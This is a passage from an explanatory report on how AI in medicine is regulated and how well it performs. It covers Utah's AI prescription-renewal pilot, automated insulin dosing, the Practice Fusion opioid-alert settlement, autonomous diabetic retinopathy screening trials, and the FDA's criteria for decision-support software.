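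The state refused the next day. Officials argued in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a doctor approved every renewal before it went out. They described the board's role as advisory and invited it to examine the data. Their argument works for the first phase, but it does not answer an objection to software authorising renewals independently, because the later phases remove the doctor's prior approval.

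The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a fuller answer on 6 May in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The Office conceded that Surescripts shows what a pharmacy supplied but not why, or what happened next. It does not reliably show blood test results, blood pressure, new diagnoses, a recent pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. But the Office argued that many human renewals are also based on limited information. Doctors covering for a colleague often work through a queue of requests with little individual review, and online clinics renew medicines for patients whose records they have never seen. Utah pharmacists may even supply an emergency refill, of up to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval.

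The board described what a renewal should involve, and the Office described what it often does involve. The Office admitted, however, that national data on how carefully doctors review renewals are limited. If doctors routinely skip the reassessment, the software has a lower standard to match. But that wouldn't show that the standard serves patients well or that automating it is harmless.

The Office itself pointed out that the comparison has weaknesses, since an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them. A critic in Drug Topics (2026) similarly objected that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but the software cannot. A patient's history also matters most in long-term illness, and the pilot is for patients with such illnesses.

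The Office rejected a strict requirement that the software have access to the patient's health record, partly because many people have no regular doctor. It preferred to require Doctronic to recommend that patients share their records or take a free video appointment, and to record why any patients declined.

It justified this partly by the choice of drugs, writing that the list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to square with the list. Levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust by blood tests, is on it, and so is metformin, which the Office itself gave as a drug for which kidney tests matter. The same memorandum proposed new laboratory requirements for several listed drugs:

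- For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and for clopidogrel, which stops platelets clumping, the software would ask about bleeding before each renewal. Patients would also need current blood tests and a doctor's visit at about 90 days, then reviews twice a year.
- For chlorthalidone, which lowers blood pressure by making the body shed salt and water, patients would need a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a visit at 90 days.
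- For long-term use of prednisone, a steroid, patients would see a doctor at 60 days and every three months afterwards.
- Flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, would leave the list altogether.

These precautions are sensible, and they amount to conceding much of the board's case. For the riskier drugs, the software could handle some renewals between visits, but a doctor would still have to reassess the patient at intervals. In a set of slides titled *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah later told the board that it had removed one drug, clarified the process for others and improved the requirements on health records.

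### What the pilot has found

The state published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the main figures, and Fierce Healthcare explains how a second doctor reviewed cases in which the first had wanted more information. Together they imply roughly the following for every 100 requests that the AI assessed:

| The AI's decision | Requests | Doctors' verdict |
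|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal | 72 | First doctor agreed: 66; only the second agreed: 4; neither agreed: 2 |
| Pass to a doctor | 28 | Appropriate: 19; overcautious: 9 |

Doctronic's advertised agreement rate of 97% comes from the top row, which counts a renewal as correct if either doctor approved it (70 out of 72). The first doctors alone agreed with 91%. Since the second doctors seem to have reviewed only disputed cases, their opinions could only raise the agreement rate. The lower figure is still respectable, because doctors agreed with the AI about as often as with one another, according to the state's slides.

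A larger problem is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the van driver's kidneys have worsened since the last blood test but the driver feels well, the software and the reviewing doctor may agree, wrongly, to renew the metformin. The AI does ask about overdue tests, and it passed some cases to doctors because new laboratory work was due. But researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, noted that public documents do not show that the system has access to test results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, likewise told Utah's board that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

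The radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained later figures, which Nonalgorithmic summarises. From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, a much smaller share than the 72% in the earlier results, perhaps because many people asked for drugs outside the list or gave up before the assessment. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns after two doctors had disagreed with the AI.

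Doctronic has reported no adverse events, but with only about 600 renewals, this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If each renewal had a 1 in 200 chance of causing serious harm, the chance of seeing no harm in 600 renewals would still be 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%. A risk much above 1 in 200 is therefore unlikely, but a risk of 1 in 1,000 would probably have gone unnoticed, and a national service could renew millions of prescriptions. Doctors also approved the renewals before they took effect, so the results are little evidence of how the software would perform alone.

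The state had no strong evidence of benefit after about three months either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, contains anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough history-taking. Officials planned to measure most outcomes in later phases.

Tanner reported that, as of 4 November 2026, the pilot was still in its first phase and a licensed practitioner authorised every request. The original twelve months had ended by then, so the state has presumably granted an extension. Ten months after the launch, the AI was still preparing decisions for doctors, despite Utah's reputation for letting AI renew prescriptions by itself.

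Utah's plans have since grown. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI. Legion's pilot covers some psychiatric medicines. Utah has asked its medical board to help assess about 40 further proposals, and its slides mention a possible licence for AI "physicians", with federal evaluation followed by a "digital residency". Doctronic wants to add injected drugs for diabetes and obesity once it has shown that the system is safe. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, considers most of the current drugs low-risk, but she warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use of AI often leads quickly to much wider use than anyone envisaged.

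### The Healthy Technology Act

Utah can waive only its own rules, and federal law lets pharmacies dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to administer them. This may be one reason Doctronic's renewals name a human prescriber.

David Schweikert, a Republican congressman from Arizona, proposed to change this in January 2025. His Healthy Technology Act would have let an AI system count as a practitioner if it had permission under both professional and product law: the state had to have authorised it to prescribe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had to have approved, cleared or otherwise authorised it.

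By that standard, the Utah pilot has only half of what it needs. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and would not tell reporters whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA said in July 2026 that it had not authorised any AI chatbot. Some lawyers and doctors think software that makes treatment decisions is a medical device, whatever the company calls it.

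The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and has not become law. Unless it is enacted first, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, as a similar bill from 2023 lapsed at the end of the previous Congress. Even if the bill became law, AI systems could prescribe only in states that allowed it.

### Insulin pumps that set the dose

Software already sets doses of insulin, which is considerably more dangerous than most of the drugs on Utah's list. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and have to replace it, but too much can leave them unconscious within hours or kill them. In 2016 the FDA approved the first system that adjusts insulin delivery automatically, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, and several others have followed.

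A sensor under the skin estimates the patient's glucose, usually every five minutes. Software predicts where the level is heading, and a pump then delivers more insulin, less, or none. A doctor prescribes the insulin and the device. On most systems, the doctor or a specialist nurse also enters the patient's background insulin rates, the amount of insulin needed for a given amount of carbohydrate, and how far one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose. The patient usually has to enter meals. The system can make 288 adjustments a day, and nobody reviews them beforehand.

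These systems work well. In 2019, Sue Brown and colleagues published a six-month trial that randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes to either an automated system or a pump and sensor without automatic control. The share of time that patients spent in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with the automated system and stayed at 59% in the other group. The difference was about 2.6 hours a day.

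A rule that a doctor must decide every dose would forbid this treatment and leave patients worse off. Defenders of the red line can answer that the doctor authorises the doses in advance by prescribing the system and setting its limits, much as one might write "one or two tablets when needed". That answer is reasonable, but it changes the rule, because the doctor now authorises a range of doses and the software chooses among them.

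The range that a prescriber leaves to a device can be wide. The iLet, which the FDA cleared in 2023, needs only the patient's body weight to start and then calculates insulin doses itself. The doctor chooses the device for the patient and can adjust the glucose target, but does not set rates or ratios. If that is enough human authorisation, a doctor could arguably write a single order telling the van driver to continue metformin for as long as a program finds it suitable. The program would then decide each renewal within limits that the prescriber had set.

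Feedback is a more important difference between the two cases than the signature. The insulin system measures the patient's glucose every few minutes and can correct a poor dose while the patient sleeps, although a failed sensor or a blocked pump can still cause harm. A renewal program receives information from the driver once every one to three months and has no sensor to detect failing kidneys. Software can safely have more freedom to set doses when monitoring is good. On that view, giving the Utah system reliable access to blood tests would help patients more than adding another name to the prescription.

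### Practice Fusion and the signature that changed nothing

Insulin pump software can choose doses safely without a doctor approving each one. But patients can be at risk even when a doctor signs everything, as the case of Practice Fusion showed. The San Francisco company gave medical practices free patient-record software that displayed alerts suggesting what the doctor might do next.

In 2016 Practice Fusion took nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer in return for an alert about pain, which the manufacturer's marketing staff helped design. The alert prompted doctors to record a patient's pain level and offered a menu of treatments that included opioids. It appeared about 230 million times before Practice Fusion withdrew it in 2019. Its purpose was to sell more extended-release opioids, which are powerful and addictive, during an epidemic of opioid deaths in the United States.

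Practice Fusion agreed in January 2020 to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil cases. Later that year, Purdue Pharma, which makes the opioid OxyContin, pleaded guilty to charges that included paying for the alert. According to prosecutors, doctors who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. This difference doesn't show how many prescriptions the alert caused, since doctors who received it may have treated more patients in pain.

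All of those prescriptions would have passed the Chinese test, because a licensed doctor had seen the patient and issued the order, and none had been generated automatically. The manufacturer had interfered two steps earlier, at the choice of drug, where most rules allow software to assist. Much like the online pharmacies, it wanted the sale to determine the prescription.

The doctors had little chance of noticing. Each saw one patient and one plausible suggestion at a time, and the screen didn't show who had paid for it. Investigators could find the scheme because they had the company's contracts and emails. A rule about signatures therefore cannot protect the choice of drug without rules on who may fund and design the software, and audits that compare prescribing across many practices.

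Eye clinics face a similar risk. Lawyers writing in Ophthalmology Management, a trade magazine, advise them to ask AI vendors which companies funded the product and whether any manufacturer influenced its recommendations. A program that reads retinal scans may also recommend how often to repeat them, and a company that sells the scanner or the treatment would profit from more frequent scans.

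## Reading eye images

In some American clinics, people with diabetes can learn from a program's report that they have retinopathy, without a doctor looking at the photograph of their eye. Chinese clinics use similar programs, but a doctor has to confirm the result. Retinal screening is among the best-studied uses of diagnostic AI, so it offers unusually good evidence of how reliable a program's grades are outside the laboratory.

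### Why the eye came first

Jin and Grzybowski (2026), in *AI: From Hype to Real-World Clinical Value*, call diabetic retinopathy screening the clearest success of AI in eye care, for reasons that are "structural as much as technical". One reason is that screening uses fundus photographs, which a camera takes quickly through the pupil without touching the eye. These colour photographs look much alike across clinics because a typical screening camera covers about 45 degrees of the retina, including the macula, which gives sharp central vision. Scans by optical coherence tomography (OCT), which show the retina's layers in cross-section, vary more between manufacturers, and programs that read them have been harder to move from one hospital to another.

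Eye specialists also agree on a grading scale. The International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale runs from no disease through mild, moderate and severe disease to proliferative disease, in which fragile new blood vessels grow and may bleed. Referable disease usually begins at "moderate" and also includes macular oedema, a swelling of the macula caused by leaking fluid. With a common scale, developers can train a program on thousands of graded photographs and then test it on others.

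Specialists who use the scale still sometimes disagree. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026), two retinal specialists graded the same Danish photographs and agreed on 93% of them. Most of the eyes were healthy, so two graders would often agree by chance. After a statistical correction for chance, the agreement was only moderate.

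The disease is common, and early treatment can often prevent blindness. Yet fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined for it as often as guidelines recommend, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). A family doctor's practice could photograph patients' eyes during an ordinary diabetes appointment, but it rarely has anyone who can grade the images.

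The program's answer can also be simple, because it only needs to separate patients who should see a specialist from those who can come back for another photograph later. If the program refers the van driver by mistake, the specialist examines the driver's eyes and sends the driver home untreated. Few other diagnostic errors are so easy to correct. Wrongly reassuring a patient is worse, because nobody is due to check that patient's eyes again for a year or more.

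### From photograph to referral

The technician first darkens the room so that the pupils widen and let in more light. For *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), researchers sealed the windows of two Indian clinics and had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes. Danish staff waited 20 seconds before photographing the second eye, because the flash makes both pupils shrink. The Guangxi draft, the Chinese trade federation's proposed standard, specifies a picture of at least 2,048 by 1,536 pixels, centred on the middle of the macula, with the edge of the optic disc clear.

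Software then checks whether the photograph shows the right part of the retina and whether its focus, colour and exposure are good enough. If not, the technician tries again. One American system allows three attempts, then three more after eye drops to widen the pupil. If those also fail, it gives no result. This check protects patients because blur can hide small haemorrhages, so a program may mistake a diseased retina for a healthy one.

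If the photograph passes, the program looks for disease. Some programs use separate detectors for haemorrhages, fatty deposits and microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the vessel walls, and then combine the results. Others learn to grade whole photographs. RetinaLyze, the Danish program that Krogh and colleagues tested, only counts red spots, and reports green for none, yellow for a few and red for more than three. It cannot detect fatty deposits or new blood vessels.

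Programs that calculate a score also need a threshold, the score above which they recommend referral. A lower threshold catches more disease and raises more false alarms. The best threshold depends on how much harm a missed case does and how many patients the local hospital can examine, as well as on accuracy, so it can vary from place to place. The study *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* found that adjusting an algorithm with data from actual screening improved its sensitivity and reduced the clinical workload.

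The last step is referral, and an accurate grade does not help a patient who never attends the appointment. Poschkamp, Ong and colleagues (2026) report in *Rerouting Eye Care* that attendance can be up to five times higher when the screening service books the appointment than when it asks the patient to arrange one.

### Two meanings of "permitted"

Poschkamp and colleagues sort eye services by who makes the first assessment and whether a person reviews it, which makes the difference between China and the United States easy to see.

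| Who assesses the patient | Where this happens |
|---|---|
| An eye doctor, in person | Ordinary care in Germany |
| A trained human grader, from photographs | Most of the English screening programme |
| Software, with a person reviewing each case | Chinese clinics |
| Software alone, which decides who needs a doctor | American clinics with authorised autonomous systems |

Zhang and Yan (2026) found in *Approval of AI-Based Medical Devices in China From 2020 to 2025* that China had approved six programs for diabetic retinopathy by June 2025. The regulator's description of each includes the words "auxiliary diagnosis". All of China's approved AI products for eye care were in the high-risk class, for which makers nearly always have to run a clinical trial. All 154 approved medical AI products, including those for eye care, were for use by health professionals.

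Practice follows the same pattern. The newspaper Science and Technology Daily described the service at Huaxia, a chain of Chinese eye hospitals, in *AI阅片，补上眼病筛查短板* (2026). Staff upload a photograph, and the software marks the lesions and grades the disease within minutes. A doctor reviews and confirms the result before the patient receives a report.

China's national science ethics committee extended the principle to research in August 2026. Its medical subcommittee's guideline on AI imaging, *人工智能医学影像研究伦理指引*, lets AI assist but requires a doctor to decide the final diagnosis and treatment, based on professional knowledge and the patient's circumstances. It also gives patients the right to know what part the software played. Researchers should test their programs across different equipment, hospitals and groups of people, and watch for declining performance once a program is in use. The guideline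 covers research and is not a law on clinical practice. Its examples are X-rays, CT, ultrasound and other hospital scans, so it covers fundus photographs only under its general definition of medical imaging.

American regulators allow more. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), the first diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine to work without a clinician interpreting the image. According to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, the system gives the result while the patient is still in the clinic and sends it directly to the electronic health record. Eyenuk's EyeArt followed in 2020, and AEYE-DS in 2022.

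The FDA authorised IDx-DR only to detect more-than-mild retinopathy in adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. A clinic could not use it to follow a patient already under treatment. The company's researchers say that the system diagnoses the disease, while *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes it as screening that identifies patients for referral "rather than rendering final diagnoses". The article also says that the manufacturer accepts liability by contract. Under either description, the system is autonomous in the usual sense, because its result takes effect for the patient before any clinician has checked the image.

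### The IDx-DR trial

The FDA relied largely on a trial that Abràmoff and colleagues ran in ten American primary-care practices. Abràmoff founded the company that developed IDx-DR. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes who had no known retinopathy. They recruited some with poorly controlled blood sugar to be sure of finding enough disease. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training.

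For the comparison, specialist photographers took new pictures of the same patients, covering more than twice as much of the retina and in three dimensions, and also took OCT scans. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin then graded those images without relying on the clinic's pictures. The researchers had agreed their targets with the FDA in advance.

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
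| Sensitivity | above 85% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | above 82.5% | 90.7% |
| Patients with usable images | – | 96.1% |

The program found 173 of the 198 patients who had more than mild disease. Most of the 25 it missed had less dangerous disease. It missed only one of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, and it found all 16 whose photographs showed proliferative disease.

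Some details make the result look weaker. Forty patients had no completed expert grading. If the program had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been about 81%. Nearly a quarter of patients needed eye drops before the program could give a result, and about one in five needed three repeat attempts at the photographs. The program rejected the images of 33 patients. A clinic that sent these patients home would have missed the ten who had disease that needed attention.

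Other details favour the program. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory, where the experts judged the same ordinary photographs as the software. In the trial the experts had much better images, so part of the drop is due to a tougher test. Human doctors also miss a good deal of disease. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examined patients with an ophthalmoscope and found 33%, 34% and 73% of it, measured against the same scale. Those studies involved different patients, so they don't prove that IDx-DR would beat a specialist, but they do make it unreasonable to compare the software with a doctor who never misses anything.

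### Newer systems and the evidence behind them

The trial is now eight years old, and newer programs perform better with fewer photographs. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of AEYE-DS, which needs one photograph of each eye where IDx-DR needs two. People with no experience of retinal photography operated the cameras. Sensitivity was 92% or 93%, specificity was between 89% and 94%, and more than 99% of patients had usable images. In the largest study, 88% of patients needed no eye drops. Two of the studies used a handheld camera, which a nurse could carry between clinics.

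Most of these researchers work for or advise the company that makes AEYE-DS. Their total of 1,210 patients also appears to count some people twice, because the 317 people in one study had already taken part in another. Still, independent graders at a reading centre set the standard for comparison, and the results are consistent across the studies.

Prevalence also affected the results of these trials. In the largest AEYE-DS study, about 12% of patients had more than mild disease, and 60% of those the program flagged had it. In the IDx-DR trial, about 24% of patients had more than mild disease, and roughly 73% of those flagged had it. IDx-DR had the lower sensitivity, but its positive results were more often correct because the disease was about twice as common among the patients it examined.

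Trials like these are not typical of the products on sale. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) looked for every AI product for analysing eye images that regulators in Europe, Australia or the United States had approved, and found 36. The European Union had approved 35, Australia eight and the United States three. Thirteen detected only diabetic retinopathy, and several others also looked for glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision.

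Ong and colleagues found no published evidence of performance for seven of the 36 programs, and only one study for each of another eight. They found 131 studies in total. Fewer than four in ten were independent of the manufacturer, and fewer than a quarter compared the program with human performance. Only 11 examined what happened when the program affected patients' care, and just one of those was a randomised trial. Researchers recorded patients' ethnicity in only about a fifth of the datasets, although a program can perform differently on retinas with more or less pigment.

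Regulators also disagree about the risk. Ten of the 35 European products were in the lowest-risk class, whereas China puts every such product in the highest. Europe's longer list may therefore reflect easier market entry as much as better technology. The FDA approves fewer products, and it was the only regulator in the review to publish summaries of the trials it relies on.

Few Americans have been screened with these systems so far. The maker of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, but Dvey-Aharon and colleagues estimate that the two earliest autonomous systems together account for under 0.1% of American diabetic eye screening. They have a rival product to sell, but Jin and Grzybowski also describe uptake as low. Permission to use the software without a doctor has evidently not been enough to make clinics buy it.

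### Whether more patients get examined

The best argument for autonomous screening is that patients might get it done. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) tested this in ACCESS, a randomised trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes, reported in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. One group had an AI eye examination during a diabetes appointment. The other received a referral to an eye doctor or optometrist and some education about why the examination mattered.

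All 81 patients in the AI group completed their examination. In the other group, 18 of 82 (22%) did so within six months. The difference is unsurprising, since the AI group only had to sit in front of a camera in a building they were already in. Clinics would be buying that convenience. But the trial did not include the option of a camera in the clinic and a human grader elsewhere, which would have spared patients the same journey.

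The program flagged 25 of the 81 patients, and 16 of those (64%) then saw an eye specialist. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the other group. That comparison makes the AI look more effective than it is, because people who have just heard that they may have an eye disease have a stronger reason to go than people due for a routine check. A retina specialist's review of the photographs put the program's specificity at about 79%, which implies that only around ten of the 25 flagged patients had the disease. The FDA had not cleared the program for patients this young.

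*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a fairer comparison, a trial in Rwanda in which AI screening identified 275 patients who needed referral. The researchers randomly assigned them to hear the AI's result immediately or to wait for a human grader. Of those who heard immediately, 51.5% attended the referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. The AI had flagged both groups, so speed probably made the difference. In October 2026, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine reported a larger effect in *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care*. Patients were almost twice as likely to attend follow-up after AI-supported screening.

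Judging by these trials, the American arrangement has a real advantage over a rule that a doctor must confirm every result. If confirmation takes days, some patients with the disease will never come back for the result. The advantage would shrink if a doctor could confirm the result while the patient was still in the clinic. A county clinic without an eye doctor would need to reach one over a fast connection.

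### Poor photographs in ordinary clinics

Field studies have found that programs can fail to flag photographs too poor to grade, a weakness that the company trials mostly avoided. Krogh and colleagues installed RetinaLyze in ten Danish general practices and then had an eye clinic re-examine 183 of the patients. The program had a category for ungradable photographs but put none in it, while human checkers judged 18.6% of them ungradable.

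The program's sensitivity was 73.7%, and 31% of its positive results were correct. When the researchers left out the poor-quality photographs, sensitivity rose to 80%. Only 19 of the images came from eyes with retinopathy, so both sensitivities are very uncertain, and the difference between them could be chance. RetinaLyze also uses an older technique than most of its competitors. But it has been on sale since 2013, and Ong and colleagues list it as being in Europe's lowest-risk class and having an image-quality check.

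Duggal and colleagues had a similar experience in northern India with newer programs. They invited five companies to submit software for a test on 250 patients. One declined, and a program with FDA approval dropped out after it raised too many false alarms in early results. The remaining three differed widely. One reported retinopathy in 89% of eyes, while human graders found it in 27%. The best had a specificity of 96% but a sensitivity of only 68%.

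The researchers asked the maker of the best program to improve it, then installed it in a community health centre in Punjab. Human graders could not grade 50 of the 686 eyes there, often because of cataract, a clouding of the lens. The program rejected only four. It found 79% of referable disease but only about a quarter of the cases of macular oedema, which threatens the central vision used for reading and driving.

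One published result from Punjab needs correcting. Duggal and colleagues report that the program had a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7% for any retinopathy. But the program flagged 124 eyes and the graders found disease in 189, so it cannot have detected 99.6% of them. The two figures fit the other data if they were swapped, which would make the sensitivity about 65%.

Software can also reject too many images. The review *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* describes a clinic where the program rejected 36% of images and the ophthalmologist only 16%. The extra rejections waste time and send more patients to specialists, but they don't falsely reassure anyone. Across the deployed systems in the review, between 3% and 24% of images were ungradable, frequently because of cataracts or small pupils, both common in older people. Patients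 with the worst photographs therefore often have other reasons to see an eye doctor, and a careful service would refer them.

Even a correct flag may achieve little if the patient doesn't then get eye care. The Punjab centre referred 64 people, and the researchers reached 28 of them by telephone. Nine of the 28 had gone to see someone about their eyes, but five of those nine had gone to places without eye care. The most common reason for not going was the harvest.

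### Britain's screening programme

The English diabetic eye screening programme shows that a health system can screen millions of people with well-organised human graders. About four million people are registered, and 3.3 million of them have routine photographs every one or two years, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Digital eye screening for people with diabetes*. Technicians take the pictures in clinics and mobile units, and trained graders, most of whom are not doctors, read them at central offices under a national protocol. The programme thus established long ago, without using AI, that a doctor need not read every photograph.

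Scotland has used an automated grader since 2011, years before the FDA authorised IDx-DR. It checks photographs first and sets aside those without disease, so that human graders can concentrate on the rest. Poschkamp and colleagues place Scotland among the services in which a person reviews every case. That seems doubtful, because the grader is meant to spare people from reading the photographs it clears, so a patient with a clear result may have had their photographs checked only by software in that screening round.

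England, Wales and Northern Ireland have been slower. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the government on screening, first reviewed automated grading in 2021. In *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026), published on 11 May, it still did not recommend the technology for the diabetic eye screening programme but opened a consultation on new evidence. Optometry Today's *UK National Screening Committee consults on use of AI* (2026) reports that this evidence suggests some systems are as effective as human graders. The Association of Optometrists' undated *FAQs* goes a little further, describing the programme as beginning to use automated grading in some areas.

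Researchers ran EyeArt on images from 30,405 consecutive screening visits in England and found a sensitivity of 95.7% for referable disease, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. That is well above the results from Denmark and Punjab, probably in part because English technicians take retinal photographs all day and the screening programme has standard rules for taking them.

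English services are testing software as a filter, much like Scotland's. A human grader looks again at everything the software flags and can remove most false alarms before they reach a hospital. This use is less cautious about missed disease, because no grader checks the photographs the software sets aside, so the software needs very high sensitivity.

### The Guangxi minimum applied to 10,000 people

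The Guangxi draft, by contrast, would have a doctor check everything. It sets a minimum of 90% sensitivity and 88% specificity for blinding diseases, giving glaucoma and the "wet" form of macular degeneration as examples. Diabetic retinopathy, which the draft lists for screening, presumably falls under the same minimum.

The draft adds other requirements to those numbers. Developers should test each program on photographs from at least three brands of equipment. Hospitals should check every quarter whether accuracy has slipped, and suspend the program from high-risk uses if it has fallen by more than 5%. They should stop using it at once if it misdiagnoses a whole batch or rejects ten photographs in a row. That last rule would catch a program that rejects too many photographs, but not one like RetinaLyze in Denmark, which rejected none.

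The draft requires a doctor's signature and forbids clinics to act on unreviewed results. It also calls for the system to send positive cases automatically to a fast-track service at a higher-level hospital, but does not specify whether the review or the referral comes first. The two rules are compatible if the referral counts as a request for a doctor's review, which is a sensible reading.

Suppose a program that just meets the minimum screens 10,000 people, of whom 3% have the disease. The 3% is an assumption, chosen to be closer to the rate in a general screening programme than in a specialist clinic.

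| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| No disease | 1,164 | 8,536 | 9,700 |
| Total | 1,434 | 8,566 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,434 people flagged, 270 (about 19%) are ill. Of the 8,566 people cleared, 8,536 (99.6%) are healthy. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because a program that cleared everybody would be right in about 97% of cases. The change in one person's risk is more informative. The van driver has a 1 in 33 chance of having the disease before the photograph. A clear result lowers that to about 1 in 286, and a flag raises it to nearly 1 in 5.

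Those odds are good enough for a referral, but the false alarms are a burden. At the same rates, screening the 3.3 million people in England's routine programme once would produce about 384,000 false alarms, which helps explain why England would want human graders to check the software's results before patients go to hospital.

They are far too poor for a certificate, because four in five certificates would be false and an employer acts on a certificate without a further examination. Even if sensitivity and specificity were both 99%, the program would flag 297 people with the disease and 97 without it, so about a quarter of the certificates would still be wrong at this low prevalence.

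A clear result covers only the disease that the program looks for, so a certificate of good health based on one could be wrong even though 99.6% of clear results are right. In the IDx-DR trial, the program did not flag six people with an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration, because it was not designed to. In Denmark, the eye clinic noted something other than retinopathy in 96 of the 183 patients, including cataract, signs of glaucoma and poor sight. Glaucoma can narrow a driver's field of vision, so an employer who read "no referable retinopathy" as "healthy eyes" could let someone drive who cannot see well enough to do so safely.

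The 30 people whose disease the program misses receive the same message as the 8,536 healthy people and go home. Under the Guangxi draft, a doctor who examined their photographs properly before signing might find some of them. In an autonomous service, they depend on the next screening. If all 30 returned and the program again caught 90%, it would find 27. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because whatever hid the disease the first time, such as a cataract or a lesion outside the picture, may hide it again, although the disease may also have advanced and become easier to see.

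The harm from the delay depends on what the program missed. Nearly all the disease missed in the IDx-DR trial did not yet threaten sight, so a year's wait would usually do little damage. The missed macular oedema in Punjab was more worrying. The wait may also be longer than a year. According to Diabetes UK, people in England with two clear results in a row are now screened every two years, so a false clear result can help postpone the next test. In the United States, where most people with diabetes do not keep to the recommended schedule, some of the 30 would not return until they noticed their sight failing.

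Poschkamp and colleagues advise that anyone with sudden loss of vision, new flashes or floating spots, or severe eye pain should go straight to a specialist, whatever the result of their last screening. A clinic that lets software send out all-clear results can print this advice on each one.

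## Telling decision support from replacement

When a screening service lets software send out all-clear letters, the software does a job that a doctor or a trained grader used to do. Whether the law treats this as support or replacement depends on the country. American regulators look at what data the software analyses and whether a doctor could check its reasoning. European rules depend on how much harm a mistake could do and whether a person can step in. In China, a doctor has to review the result and sign. A draft law in Utah would also define what counts as a review.

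A product that fails the American test needs FDA authorisation before it goes on sale, while a Chinese clinic that issues a prescription without a doctor's decision has broken the rules even if the product works well.

### The American test for unregulated software

In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so companies can sell it without the FDA's authorisation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies this exemption. The current version dates from 29 January and replaced one that was only three weeks old. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

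1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the electrical trace of a heartbeat.
2. It works with the kind of medical information that clinicians discuss, such as symptoms, single test results and published guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

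A retinal grading program fails the first condition even if an ophthalmologist rechecks every photograph. So does software that only sharpens a scan or measures something on it. The agency does not intend to regulate, for example, a program that summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis for the radiologist to finalise, but it would regulate one that also analysed the scan. By the same logic, software that took an eye doctor's written grade for the van driver and recommended a referral could go unregulated. Purpose also matters, because a retinal scanner that controls entry to a building is not a medical device.

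The image rule is therefore a poor guide to whether software replaces anyone, and not an especially good guide to whether a doctor can check the software. An eye specialist can look at the driver's photograph and disagree with the grade within a minute, whereas a drug recommendation drawn from dozens of entries in a patient's record may take much longer to check. According to the guidance, the agency has regulated image software for many years, and that history probably explains the rule better than ease of checking does.

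The same distinction applies to measurements. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but repeated readings from a sensor count as a pattern. Software that suggests metformin after a laboratory test may therefore be exempt, while the software in an automated insulin pump is not.

### What the FDA relaxed in 2026

The third condition used to be a serious obstacle for software that gave one answer instead of a list of options. A single specific recommendation still fails the condition, but the FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospitalization and earlier antibiotics.

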